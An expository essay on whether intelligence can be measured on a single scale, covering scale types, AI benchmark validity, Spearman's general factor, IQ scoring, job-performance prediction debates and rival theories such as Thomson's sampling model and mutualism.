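# Can Intelligence Be Measured on a Single Scale?

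## What it takes to put intelligence on one scale

Intelligence usually means whatever makes some minds better than others at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested for it since the early twentieth century and have long disputed whether it is one quantity, like weight, or a collection of separate abilities. AI developers and forecasters now face the same dispute, because they often plot successive systems on a single rising line and describe future systems as more intelligent than people by some margin.

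In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman (2025), chief executive of OpenAI, described intelligence as a single quantity. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly data and computing power. If this logarithmic relationship holds, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Altman also wrote that the value to society of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Yet in the same essay he described a future software-engineering agent as "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", which is hard to represent on a single scale.

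In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in his newsletter Notes from the Circus, Mike Brock (2026) objected that the assumption behind such sentences "has never been earned". He took the argument from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held in 1997 that the amounts of a quantity must be ordered and that larger amounts must consist of smaller ones, as two metres consist of one metre and another metre. Finding out whether an attribute has these properties is a separate scientific task from building a test that yields numbers. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) accused his own discipline of never critically testing the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities, and of ignoring that omission.

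### Scores, weights and dominance

A scalar measure gives each system a single number, so anyone can rank any two systems. A profile is a list of separate scores, one for each domain. A domain here means a class of tasks or situations that draw on similar knowledge and skills, such as mathematics or social judgement.

The usual way to turn a profile of scores into a single number is a weighted average, which multiplies each domain's score by a weight reflecting its importance and adds the results. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. Any set of positive weights then ranks the dominant system first, because none of its weighted scores is lower and at least one is higher. If neither system dominates and their profiles differ, each scores higher in at least one domain, and whoever chooses the weights can put either one first.

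Three invented systems, with scores out of 100, show both cases.

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Social judgement | Average, equal weights | Average, mathematics counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 45 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

B beats A when the three domains have equal weights, but A beats B when mathematics counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Both weightings are reasonable, and an engineering firm might prefer the second. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, A leads when mathematics counts for more than 40 per cent and B leads when it counts for less. We cannot determine from the scores which side of that figure is correct. C comes last whatever the weights, because both A and B dominate it.

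Many ordinary words behave this way. In *Multidimensional adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss "healthy". Whether Suzy is healthier overall than Bill depends on how they compare in several respects. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that there will often be more than one admissible way to combine these respects, which makes such comparisons vague. This vagueness affects only some comparisons. In the table, it leaves unsettled whether A is more intelligent than B, but A is still more intelligent than C.

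### Kinds of scale

The averages in the table also assume that a one-point difference means the same amount anywhere on the scale, which is true only for some kinds of scale. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent most of the 1930s debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its members remained about as divided as before. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

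On an **ordinal scale** only order has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have finished a second or a minute ahead. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. It ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Brock points out that corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

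On an **interval scale**, such as Celsius temperature, differences have meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero point is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer double the second. On a **ratio scale**, such as length or mass, zero means none of the attribute, and "twice as much" stays true in any units.

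Stevens held that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales, and that they do not need to define zero intelligence. IQ fits this description. A modern IQ score expresses how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

Altman's sentence makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on at least an interval scale, where equal differences in score mean equal differences in intelligence. If scores only rank intelligence, we can replace each score with ten raised to the power of that score, because the ranking stays the same. Intelligence is then directly proportional to resources rather than to their logarithm. Another rescaling that keeps the ranking would make intelligence level off below a ceiling. A ranking can therefore support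 the claim that more resources bring more intelligence, which is still substantial, but not a claim about equal steps.

Scale type also affects the weighting problem. Suppose the mathematics test in the table were replaced with a harder one, on which A scores 70, B 55 and C 50. The order within mathematics would be the same. But with mathematics still counting for half, A's average would fall to 62.5 and B's to 65, so B would lead under the weights that had favoured A. C would still be last. A weighted average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, in units that are comparable across domains, while dominance depends only on the order within each domain. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, address the even harder problem of combining dimensions measured on different types of scale.

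None of this proves that intelligence must stay ordinal. Later methods of measuring hardness, those of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, represent it on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Nor does a quantity need an operation like laying rods end to end to be measured on more than an ordinal scale. The encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science* describes Luce and Tukey's 1964 result that if two attributes jointly produce a third, as temperature and pressure determine the volume of a gas, and the outcomes keep to certain patterns of order, then one can construct additive scales for both attributes. Brock's complaint is best read as being about missing evidence, which might turn up.

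Treating the intervals as equal also has a practical defence. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly improper, often gives useful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps are. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* goes further and calls the strict division between ordinal and interval scales too blunt a guide for working scientists. That seems right for a rough comparison of two school classes, but a forecast that extends a line far beyond the existing scores depends much more on the steps being equal.

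### What a test score stands for

A flawless scale can still measure the wrong thing. The terms psychologists use to discuss this problem begin with correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Height and shoe size correlate positively because tall people tend to have large feet. A correlation describes a group, not what goes on inside any one member, and it can change with the group. If everyone in a group is exactly 180 centimetres tall, for example, height can't correlate with anything because it doesn't vary.

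A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to test AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a capability a "construct", social scientists' term for a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, no one can measure directly.

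Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Part of the evidence for it comes from correlations. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is little reason to think the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematics in particular. They may all be measuring some general ability, or just skill at taking benchmarks.

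A test's content can also limit what its scores show. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Their team of 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and where authors defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. The definition of "intelligence", the team's own example, is as contested as any, and a high score on a poor proxy for it may be irrelevant or misleading.

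### Realists and pluralists

Some of the disagreement is about what there is to measure. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers work from two opposed conceptions of intelligence, mostly without stating them.

Intelligence realism, in their account, holds that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that we can meaningfully rank systems by how well they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism denies all three claims. It holds that there are many such processes with no common measure, that we can understand each only within the setting in which it evolved or operates, and that comparisons of "intelligence" across systems are therefore impossible or meaningless.

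*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes one formula that places any system, whatever it is made of, on a single continuum. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) instead describes a space of many dimensions in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model each occupy a different region. The second proposal is milder than strict pluralism because the systems share the same dimensions and can be compared along each one.

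On featureless ground, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the directions and distances it has travelled. That method would work badly in a forest, which has many obstacles and landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues use this contrast to argue against the realist that either there is no universal optimum or what counts as optimal depends on the surroundings. The realist can answer that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is the observer's own description, read into the animal. This reply seems too strong, because observers also impose the description "flight" on bats and beetles and can still compare how far each gets.

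Pluralism also has a problem, which the same authors describe. If intelligence is any cognitive strategy that enables a creature to succeed in its environment, then every surviving species has it, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is in a given environment. This is useful, but "more dangerous to people than" still compares systems, so it needs its own scale and evidence.

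Few researchers need to take either extreme position. Someone who believes in a universal process can still test domain by domain, because no universal test is feasible yet, and someone who believes in many kinds of intelligence can still try to break each into its component algorithms. Multi-task benchmarks often combine the two approaches by reporting separate domain scores and then an overall ranking. As its authors acknowledge, the realist label also combines two separable beliefs, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. A person may believe that mathematical and social ability are both real but that no sum of the two is.

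### Prediction, cause and decision

Much of the disagreement over a single scale comes from treating three questions as one: whether a single number predicts performance well, whether that number reflects a single cause, and whether it is enough for the decision at hand.

Prediction is the easiest to check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each AI model one capability number and finds that these numbers predict benchmark scores well. It also acknowledges that capabilities probably depend on a range of skills, and that a model that leads in coding may trail at multimodal tasks, which combine text with images or other media.

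Good prediction does not establish a common cause. A car's mileage predicts its repair bills, although the brakes, clutch and battery wear out by separate processes. Psychologists extract a single dimension, the general factor, from the correlations among human test scores. Brock similarly argues that these correlations could arise because separate abilities help one another develop. Even finding a common cause would not settle how much the remaining differences between domains matter to someone choosing a system.

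Whether an average is enough depends on the decision. An investor who wants to know whether this year's models are better than last year's may need only the average. A charity choosing a system to answer a crisis line should look at the social-judgement column, where B beats A by 30 points, because an average that puts A first would mislead it. Judging how dangerous a machine is also requires looking at specific abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared people facing machines of greater intelligence to gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock (2026) replies in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the comparison leaves out which capacities would give a machine such power. Somebody has to identify what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

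## The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. This is the best evidence for putting human intelligence on a single scale. It dates back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's school performance with their ability to tell apart musical tones, shades of grey and weights.

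He tested the 24 oldest children of a Berkshire village school one at a time in his own house. He tested pitch with a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, looking for the smallest difference between two notes that a child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. He also tested pitch at a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow, where 33 boys gave complete results. These are the correlations he reported for the boys there who took music lessons.

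| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen are positive, and they average 0.61. Musical talent went with marks in Classics more closely than with an ear for pitch.

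Measurement errors lower correlations. If a child's place in the pitch test would be different next week, nothing else can correlate perfectly with it. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two kinds of measure by the square root of the product of the correlations within each kind. In the village school, estimates of the children's intelligence correlated with their sensory discrimination at 0.38 on average. The intelligence estimates correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25, so the corrected correlation was 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. To check the method, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the formula gave 1.00, the correct value, because they had aimed at the same bands.

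Spearman inferred that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw, to differing degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether there is one such function or several, which is still disputed. His evidence was thin, because the groups were small and two of his corrected correlations came to 1.01 and 1.04, although no correlation can exceed 1. He himself asked for much broader evidence, and he had already found an exception. Two Latin exercises had so much in common with each other, as did two French ones, that the corrected correlation between the languages was only 0.86.

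Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the people tested, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychological science. In broad sets of tests, the correlations average about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for the largest shared part of the differences in scores, and it explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in these sets.

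### How much of the variation one factor takes up

Those two figures are closely related, and a little arithmetic shows how. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If we rescale every test to a variance of 1, then *k* tests have a total variance of *k*. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of this total as possible, using weights whose squares add up to 1. When every pair of tests correlates at the same value *r*, no test deserves more weight than another, so each gets 1/√*k*. The weighted sum then has a variance of

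(1/*k*) × [*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*] = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

and dividing by the total gives its share:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for (1 + 1.5) / 4, or 62.5 per cent, of the variance in their standardized scores. For ten tests that correlate at 0.45, the share is (1 + 4.05) / 10, or about 50 per cent.

As the number of tests grows, the first component's share of the variance falls towards *r*, so a hundred tests correlated at 0.45 give 45.6 per cent. The share also cannot drop below 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of tests. Even four uncorrelated tests would have a first component with 25 per cent of the variance, so the percentage means little unless we also know how many tests went into it. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, keeps only what the tests have in common, so with equal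 correlations the general factor's share is exactly *r*, however many tests there are.

Real correlations between tests vary, but the formula still comes close. In a Scottish sample that took the eleven parts of the WAIS-R, an IQ test for adults, the correlations ranged from 0.14 (between repeating digits and assembling objects) to 0.72 (between vocabulary and general information), with an average of about 0.42. For eleven tests with that average, the formula gives a general factor that accounts for 47 per cent of the variance, compared with 48 per cent in the actual data.

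The rest of the variance comes partly from abilities that a few similar tests share, such as skill with words or shapes, partly from skills that only one test requires, and partly from error, such as lucky guesses and lapses of attention. These influences matter less for a total score than for a single test, because independent influences partly cancel when we add tests together. If one factor underlies ten tests that correlate with each other at 0.45, their sum correlates with that factor at √(4.5/5.05), or 0.94.

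The general factor leaves out a lot about any one person, however. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and both are scored like IQ tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, the gap between a person's two scores also has a standard deviation of 15. If the scores are normally distributed, about a third of people will have a gap of at least 15 points. Some of these gaps are measurement error and would disappear if the person were tested again. Others are real strengths and weaknesses, which a total score doesn't show.

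### How an IQ score is made

"IQ" stands for "intelligence quotient" because it was originally a quotient. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average fifteen-year-old had an IQ of 150. The formula doesn't make sense for adults, since a typical forty-year-old does not answer test questions any better than a typical thirty-year-old.

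Modern test publishers give the test to a large sample of people, grouped by age, and find what fraction of each age group scored below each raw score. They convert this rank to *z*, which is how many standard deviations above or below average a person of that rank would be on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The person's IQ is 100 + 15*z*.

| IQ | *z* | Share of the age group scoring lower |
|---|---|---|
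| 70 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 85 | −1 | 15.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 115 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 150 | 3.33 | 99.96% |

An IQ of 150 means that roughly one person in 2,300 scores that high, not that the person is 50 per cent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Some older tests used a standard deviation of 24 instead of 15, and the same person would have scored 180 on them.

IQ scores follow a normal curve because test publishers convert ranks into scores that fit one, whatever the distribution of the underlying trait. The 15 points from 100 to 115 and the 15 from 130 to 145 are equal distances along the curve. They are equal amounts of intelligence only if intelligence itself follows a normal curve, and we can't tell from the ranks whether it does.

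In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow working definition, to be widened when observation allowed, though people often quote it as a joke at the testers' expense. He thought a more technical word would have been better, since "intelligence" ordinarily means much more. His definition makes it trivially true that IQ tests measure intelligence, but leaves open whether the scores relate to life outside the testing room.

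### What IQ predicts

Intelligence test scores are correlated with school achievement. Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath (2018), in *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement*, pooled 74 studies with 80,145 participants and found an average correlation with achievement of 0.44 for intelligence and 0.27 for motivation. Together, the two predictors accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in achievement. *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance* reports a lower correlation with intelligence, 0.37, from 27 studies. Across 240 samples with 105,185 participants, the correlation with school grades was 0.54 after corrections for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. Such corrections explain part of the difference between published estimates, and they are also central to a much angrier dispute about how well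 test scores predict job performance.

For two decades, psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51 between general cognitive ability and job performance, from a summary that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued for 0.31 instead and listed a still lower update of 0.23. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) uses only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. Their average correlation is 0.16 in the raw data and 0.22 after correction.

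The argument depends on range restriction. An employer can observe the performance only of people it has hired, and if it hired them for their test scores, those scores will vary less than the scores of all applicants. Suppose they spread only two-thirds as widely. A correlation of 0.50 between scores and performance among the applicants would then be about 0.36 among the employees, and an analyst who wants the figure for applicants has to adjust it upward.

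Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to how earlier analysts used it. Those analysts estimated range restriction from studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired, then applied the same estimates to studies of existing employees, which make up about 80 per cent of the total. Few of those employees had got their jobs through the test under study, so their scores should be only slightly bunched and the correction far too big.

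In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reply that this argument relies on reasoning where it should use data. They say that 88 per cent of the studies behind the revised estimate used a test battery from the United States Employment Service, whose manual gives the spread of scores in every sample. The spread was narrower than in the working population. Sackett and colleagues answer in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correcting for range restriction wherever the necessary information exists, and that omitting the correction usually causes only a modest underestimate.

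Part of the explanation may be that ability now predicts job performance less well than it once did. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep drop over time, with or without corrections. At the extremes, the share of variance in performance that ability accounted for fell from 42.3 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the drop to rising education, because employers now screen by degree and the applicants for a given job therefore differ less in ability than they used to. If that is right, the low recent figures are the relevant ones for employers, but they understate how much ability would matter across the whole population.

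The correlation between test scores and job performance also depends on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) gives a correlation of 0.27 when supervisors rate the workers and 0.49 when the workers take hands-on tests of the job. A supervisor's rating may reflect likeability as much as skill. The debate is unresolved, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) has since reaffirmed the case for using cognitive tests in hiring and admissions.

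Even the lowest of these estimates is above zero, which is notable for a single score used across very different jobs. But a correlation of 0.22 leaves 95 per cent of the variance in performance unexplained, and one of 0.51 leaves 74 per cent. In Sackett's comparison, the best single predictor is a structured interview about the particular job, at 0.42. Narrow abilities also improve prediction somewhat, especially those that correlate least with *g*.

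### Separate abilities and the hierarchy that absorbed them

In Spearman's model, tests share only a single factor, *g*, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.63. For any four tests, *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ must equal *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃, because both products contain the same four loadings. Cyril Burt and others soon had data that broke this rule. For instance, two tests of verbal skill correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* allow.

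In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced *g* with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He could do this because factor analysis does not give a unique answer. It represents the tests as points in a space, and the analyst chooses the axes. A main axis through the middle of all the points can give a large general factor, while several axes through separate clusters can give verbal, spatial and numerical abilities with no general factor. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations equally well, just as a map stays accurate if its grid is turned.

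Thurstone at first kept his axes at right angles, which makes the abilities uncorrelated. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that a general factor also fitted the data. When he later allowed the axes to lean towards the clusters, the abilities correlated positively, and a factor analysis of the abilities could recover *g*.

Most psychologists now accept a hierarchy that includes both a general factor and more specific abilities. In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and sorted abilities into three levels. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, although Horn never accepted a general factor. It puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing, processing speed, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the base. A psychologist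 can therefore report one score, about ten, or several dozen from the same test results, and has to choose the level that suits the purpose.

Howard Gardner rejected the whole approach in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic (recognising kinds of plants, animals and other natural things). He looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy or spare independently of others, that appear in isolation in prodigies, and that have a plausible evolutionary history, rather than deriving the intelligences from test scores.

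Visser, Ashton and Vernon tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Most of the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests had substantial loadings on a common factor. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests were less closely related to it. Gardner objected that the tests relied too much on language and logic, even when they were meant to measure other abilities. He may be right about some of them, but without tests that he would accept, there is little evidence that the intelligences are independent.

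His list does draw attention to how psychologists choose tests. They rarely include dancing or self-knowledge in an IQ battery. If they had always included them, the average correlation between tests would be lower and *g* would account for less of the variation in scores.

### Is *g* a thing?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) of reifying *g*, which means treating an abstraction as an object in the head. He argued that any set of measures that correlate positively will yield a strong first component, whether or not they have a common cause. His examples were his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies, which had all risen over the same years and so would produce one too. He also argued from Thurstone's result that *g* cannot be a real object if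 turning the axes makes it disappear.

Defenders of *g* answer that the correlations themselves are a discovery. Mental tests might have been uncorrelated, or negatively correlated if time spent on one skill came at the expense of others. Rotating the axes does not remove the correlations. Defenders can also show that *g* does not depend much on the choice of tests. In a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues, 436 adults took three test batteries, and the three general factors correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. Scores on *g* are also partly heritable and correlate modestly with brain size.

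These are good answers to the objection that *g* is an artefact of the method. They are weaker evidence that *g* is a single cause, because a sum of separate things, such as a household's total wealth, could pass the same checks.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, put the choice between a cause and a summary in terms of thermometers and economic indices. If a row of cheap thermometers all show higher readings on the same days, one real quantity, temperature, moves them all, and a factor analysis of the readings recovers it. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but nobody thinks that the index causes them. According to van der Maas and colleagues, psychologists have proposed various things that *g* might be, and a century of research has brought no consensus. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely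 or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* also describes a lively debate over its meaning, in which Spearman's mental energy and a general mental speed are among the candidates.

Test scores don't determine a person's *g* exactly. A one-factor model of ten tests has eleven unknowns for each person (*g* and one specific factor per test) but only ten scores to find them from, so many sets of *g* scores fit the same results. If the ten tests correlate at 0.45, two sets that fit equally well could correlate with each other at as little as 0.78. Testers use the best estimate and ignore the alternatives, which is reasonable for most people but less reliable for comparing two people with nearly equal scores.

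### Thomson's many elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, used a short argument in 1916 to show that the correlations Spearman explained with a general factor could arise without one.

Suppose the mind contains a large number *N* of independent elements. They could be habits, bits of knowledge or nerve connections, and a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each element varies across people with a variance of 1. A test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements it draws on. If test 1 samples a fraction *p*₁ and test 2 a fraction *p*₂, then:

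- The variance of test 1 is *Np*₁, because it adds up *Np*₁ independent elements. The variance of test 2 is *Np*₂.
- The two tests have *Np*₁*p*₂ elements in common on average, and since only common elements can make the scores vary together, this is also their covariance.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances: *Np*₁*p*₂ / √(*Np*₁ × *Np*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

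If there are 1,000 elements, a test that samples 600 of them and one that samples 300 will share about 180 and correlate at 180 / √(600 × 300), or 0.42.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Since √(*p*₁*p*₂) equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, Thomson's tests have the same correlations as tests with loadings of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂ on a general factor. They also satisfy Spearman's rule for sets of four. The two theories cannot be distinguished by any statistical analysis of the correlations, although one has a single common cause and the other has a thousand causes, none of them present in every test.

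The model still contains a single number, the total of a person's elements. Test 1 correlates with this total at *Np*₁ / √(*Np*₁ × *N*), which is √*p*₁ again, so the total behaves as *g* should. If Thomson was right, ranking people by *g* would be sensible and would mean ranking them by this total, but the only way to raise *g* would be to raise the elements.

Critics of sampling theories, including Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, point to findings that seem not to fit these theories. Some very narrow tests, which ought to sample few elements, have high loadings on *g*. Some tests with no obvious shared content correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are firmly established. The point about narrow tests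 is also weaker than it sounds, because a test that looks simple may draw on many processes.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, assumes that abilities help one another to grow, whereas Thomson's elements never affect one another. A child who knows more words can follow more complicated explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. As a result, abilities that began as unrelated become correlated.

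The mathematics comes from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit one another. Let *x*ᵢ be the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ its rate of growth, *K*ᵢ the limit it would reach on its own, and *M*ᵢⱼ the strength of the help it gets from ability *j*:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

The first term on the right is ordinary S-shaped growth, fast in the middle and slower as the ability nears its limit. The sum adds the help from all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, and cancelling the common factors then leaves

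*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. With just two abilities that help each other equally, with strength *c*, the first ends at (*K*₁ + *cK*₂)/(1 − *c*²) and the second at (*K*₂ + *cK*₁)/(1 − *c*²). Both limits now affect both abilities. If the limits vary equally among people and are uncorrelated, the finished abilities correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). A strength of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47, about what real tests show.

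van der Maas and colleagues report that when all the interactions are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as one factor with equal loadings. As with Thomson's theory, test scores from a single occasion cannot decide the matter.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway returned to Thomson's idea in 2016 but replaced its assumption that tests sample all mental processes equally. In their process overlap theory, tests draw most often on general-purpose processes, such as holding information in mind and keeping attention on the task, and less often on processes that serve only one domain, such as rotating a shape mentally. Scores on a vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle then correlate because both tests draw on some of the same general processes, even though no single process has to be involved in every test.

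The theory also holds that strength in one process cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Someone with an excellent eye for shapes will still fail a puzzle if she loses track of its rules halfway through. A weak general process therefore limits performance in many domains at once. The theory predicts that tests will correlate more strongly among people with low scores, for whom this limit matters most.

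*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* prefers process overlap theory to a theory based on *g*, arguing that it is more parsimonious, better for equity and a better guide to where interventions might help. Equity may be a reason to design tests differently, but it isn't evidence about how the mind works. The parsimony is also debatable, since process overlap theory replaces one unknown cause with several processes that researchers still have to measure separately.

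### What could tell these theories apart

Testing the same people repeatedly is more informative than testing them once. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* compares three accounts of how vocabulary and reasoning develop, using tests of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were retested about a year and a half later on average. If *g* drives both abilities, they should rise together and neither should affect the other's growth. If people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, good reasoning should speed up vocabulary growth, but a large vocabulary should not speed up growth in reasoning. Mutualism predicts that each ability helps the other grow. The data fit this prediction, as people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning and better reasoners gained more vocabulary.

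This is the most direct evidence for mutualism so far, but it is limited to two abilities, measured on two occasions, after most mental growth is over. A third influence, such as a demanding school, might also give people with large vocabularies better practice in reasoning.

The theory that abilities become correlated by strengthening one another implies that the correlations should be weak in early childhood and grow stronger. The psychologist Gilles Gignac found that *g* was stable from the age of three and took this as evidence against the theory. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong and that the theory does not require what he assumed.

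Experiments would be more decisive. If there is a single cause, anything that changes it should change scores on every test, especially those with high loadings. If mutualism is true, a long course of vocabulary training should eventually improve reasoning. Training mostly improves the practised skill and closely related ones, which seems to count against mutualism. But van der Maas and colleagues point out that weak links between a few of the abilities, even if some of those links are harmful, are enough to produce positive correlations among all of them. That makes the theory compatible with the poor results of training, but also harder to refute.

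The theories are compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a common cause, overlapping tests and mutual help between abilities may all contribute, and they propose a model that combines them. Which theory is right hardly matters for predicting school grades, but it matters a lot for claims about minds unlike ours. A single underlying cause might exist in other kinds of mind, but correlations that come from human childhood or from how humans share attention between tasks might not.

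### Within a population and across species

A general factor, like the correlations behind it, describes a group of people and not the make-up of any one mind. The fact that *g* accounts for half of the variance does not mean that half of anyone's thinking is general. A group of people with identical abilities would have no *g* at all, though each of them could think. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that *g*-theory moves from a pattern in many people's scores to a psychological property inside each person. That step needs evidence about how minds work, which factor analysis cannot supply. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess, where knowing that hours of practice explain who plays better tells us almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move.

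The analysis also doesn't detect abilities that all healthy people have to much the same degree. Recognising a chair from an unfamiliar angle takes sophisticated perception, but adults do it about equally well, so it adds almost nothing to *g*.

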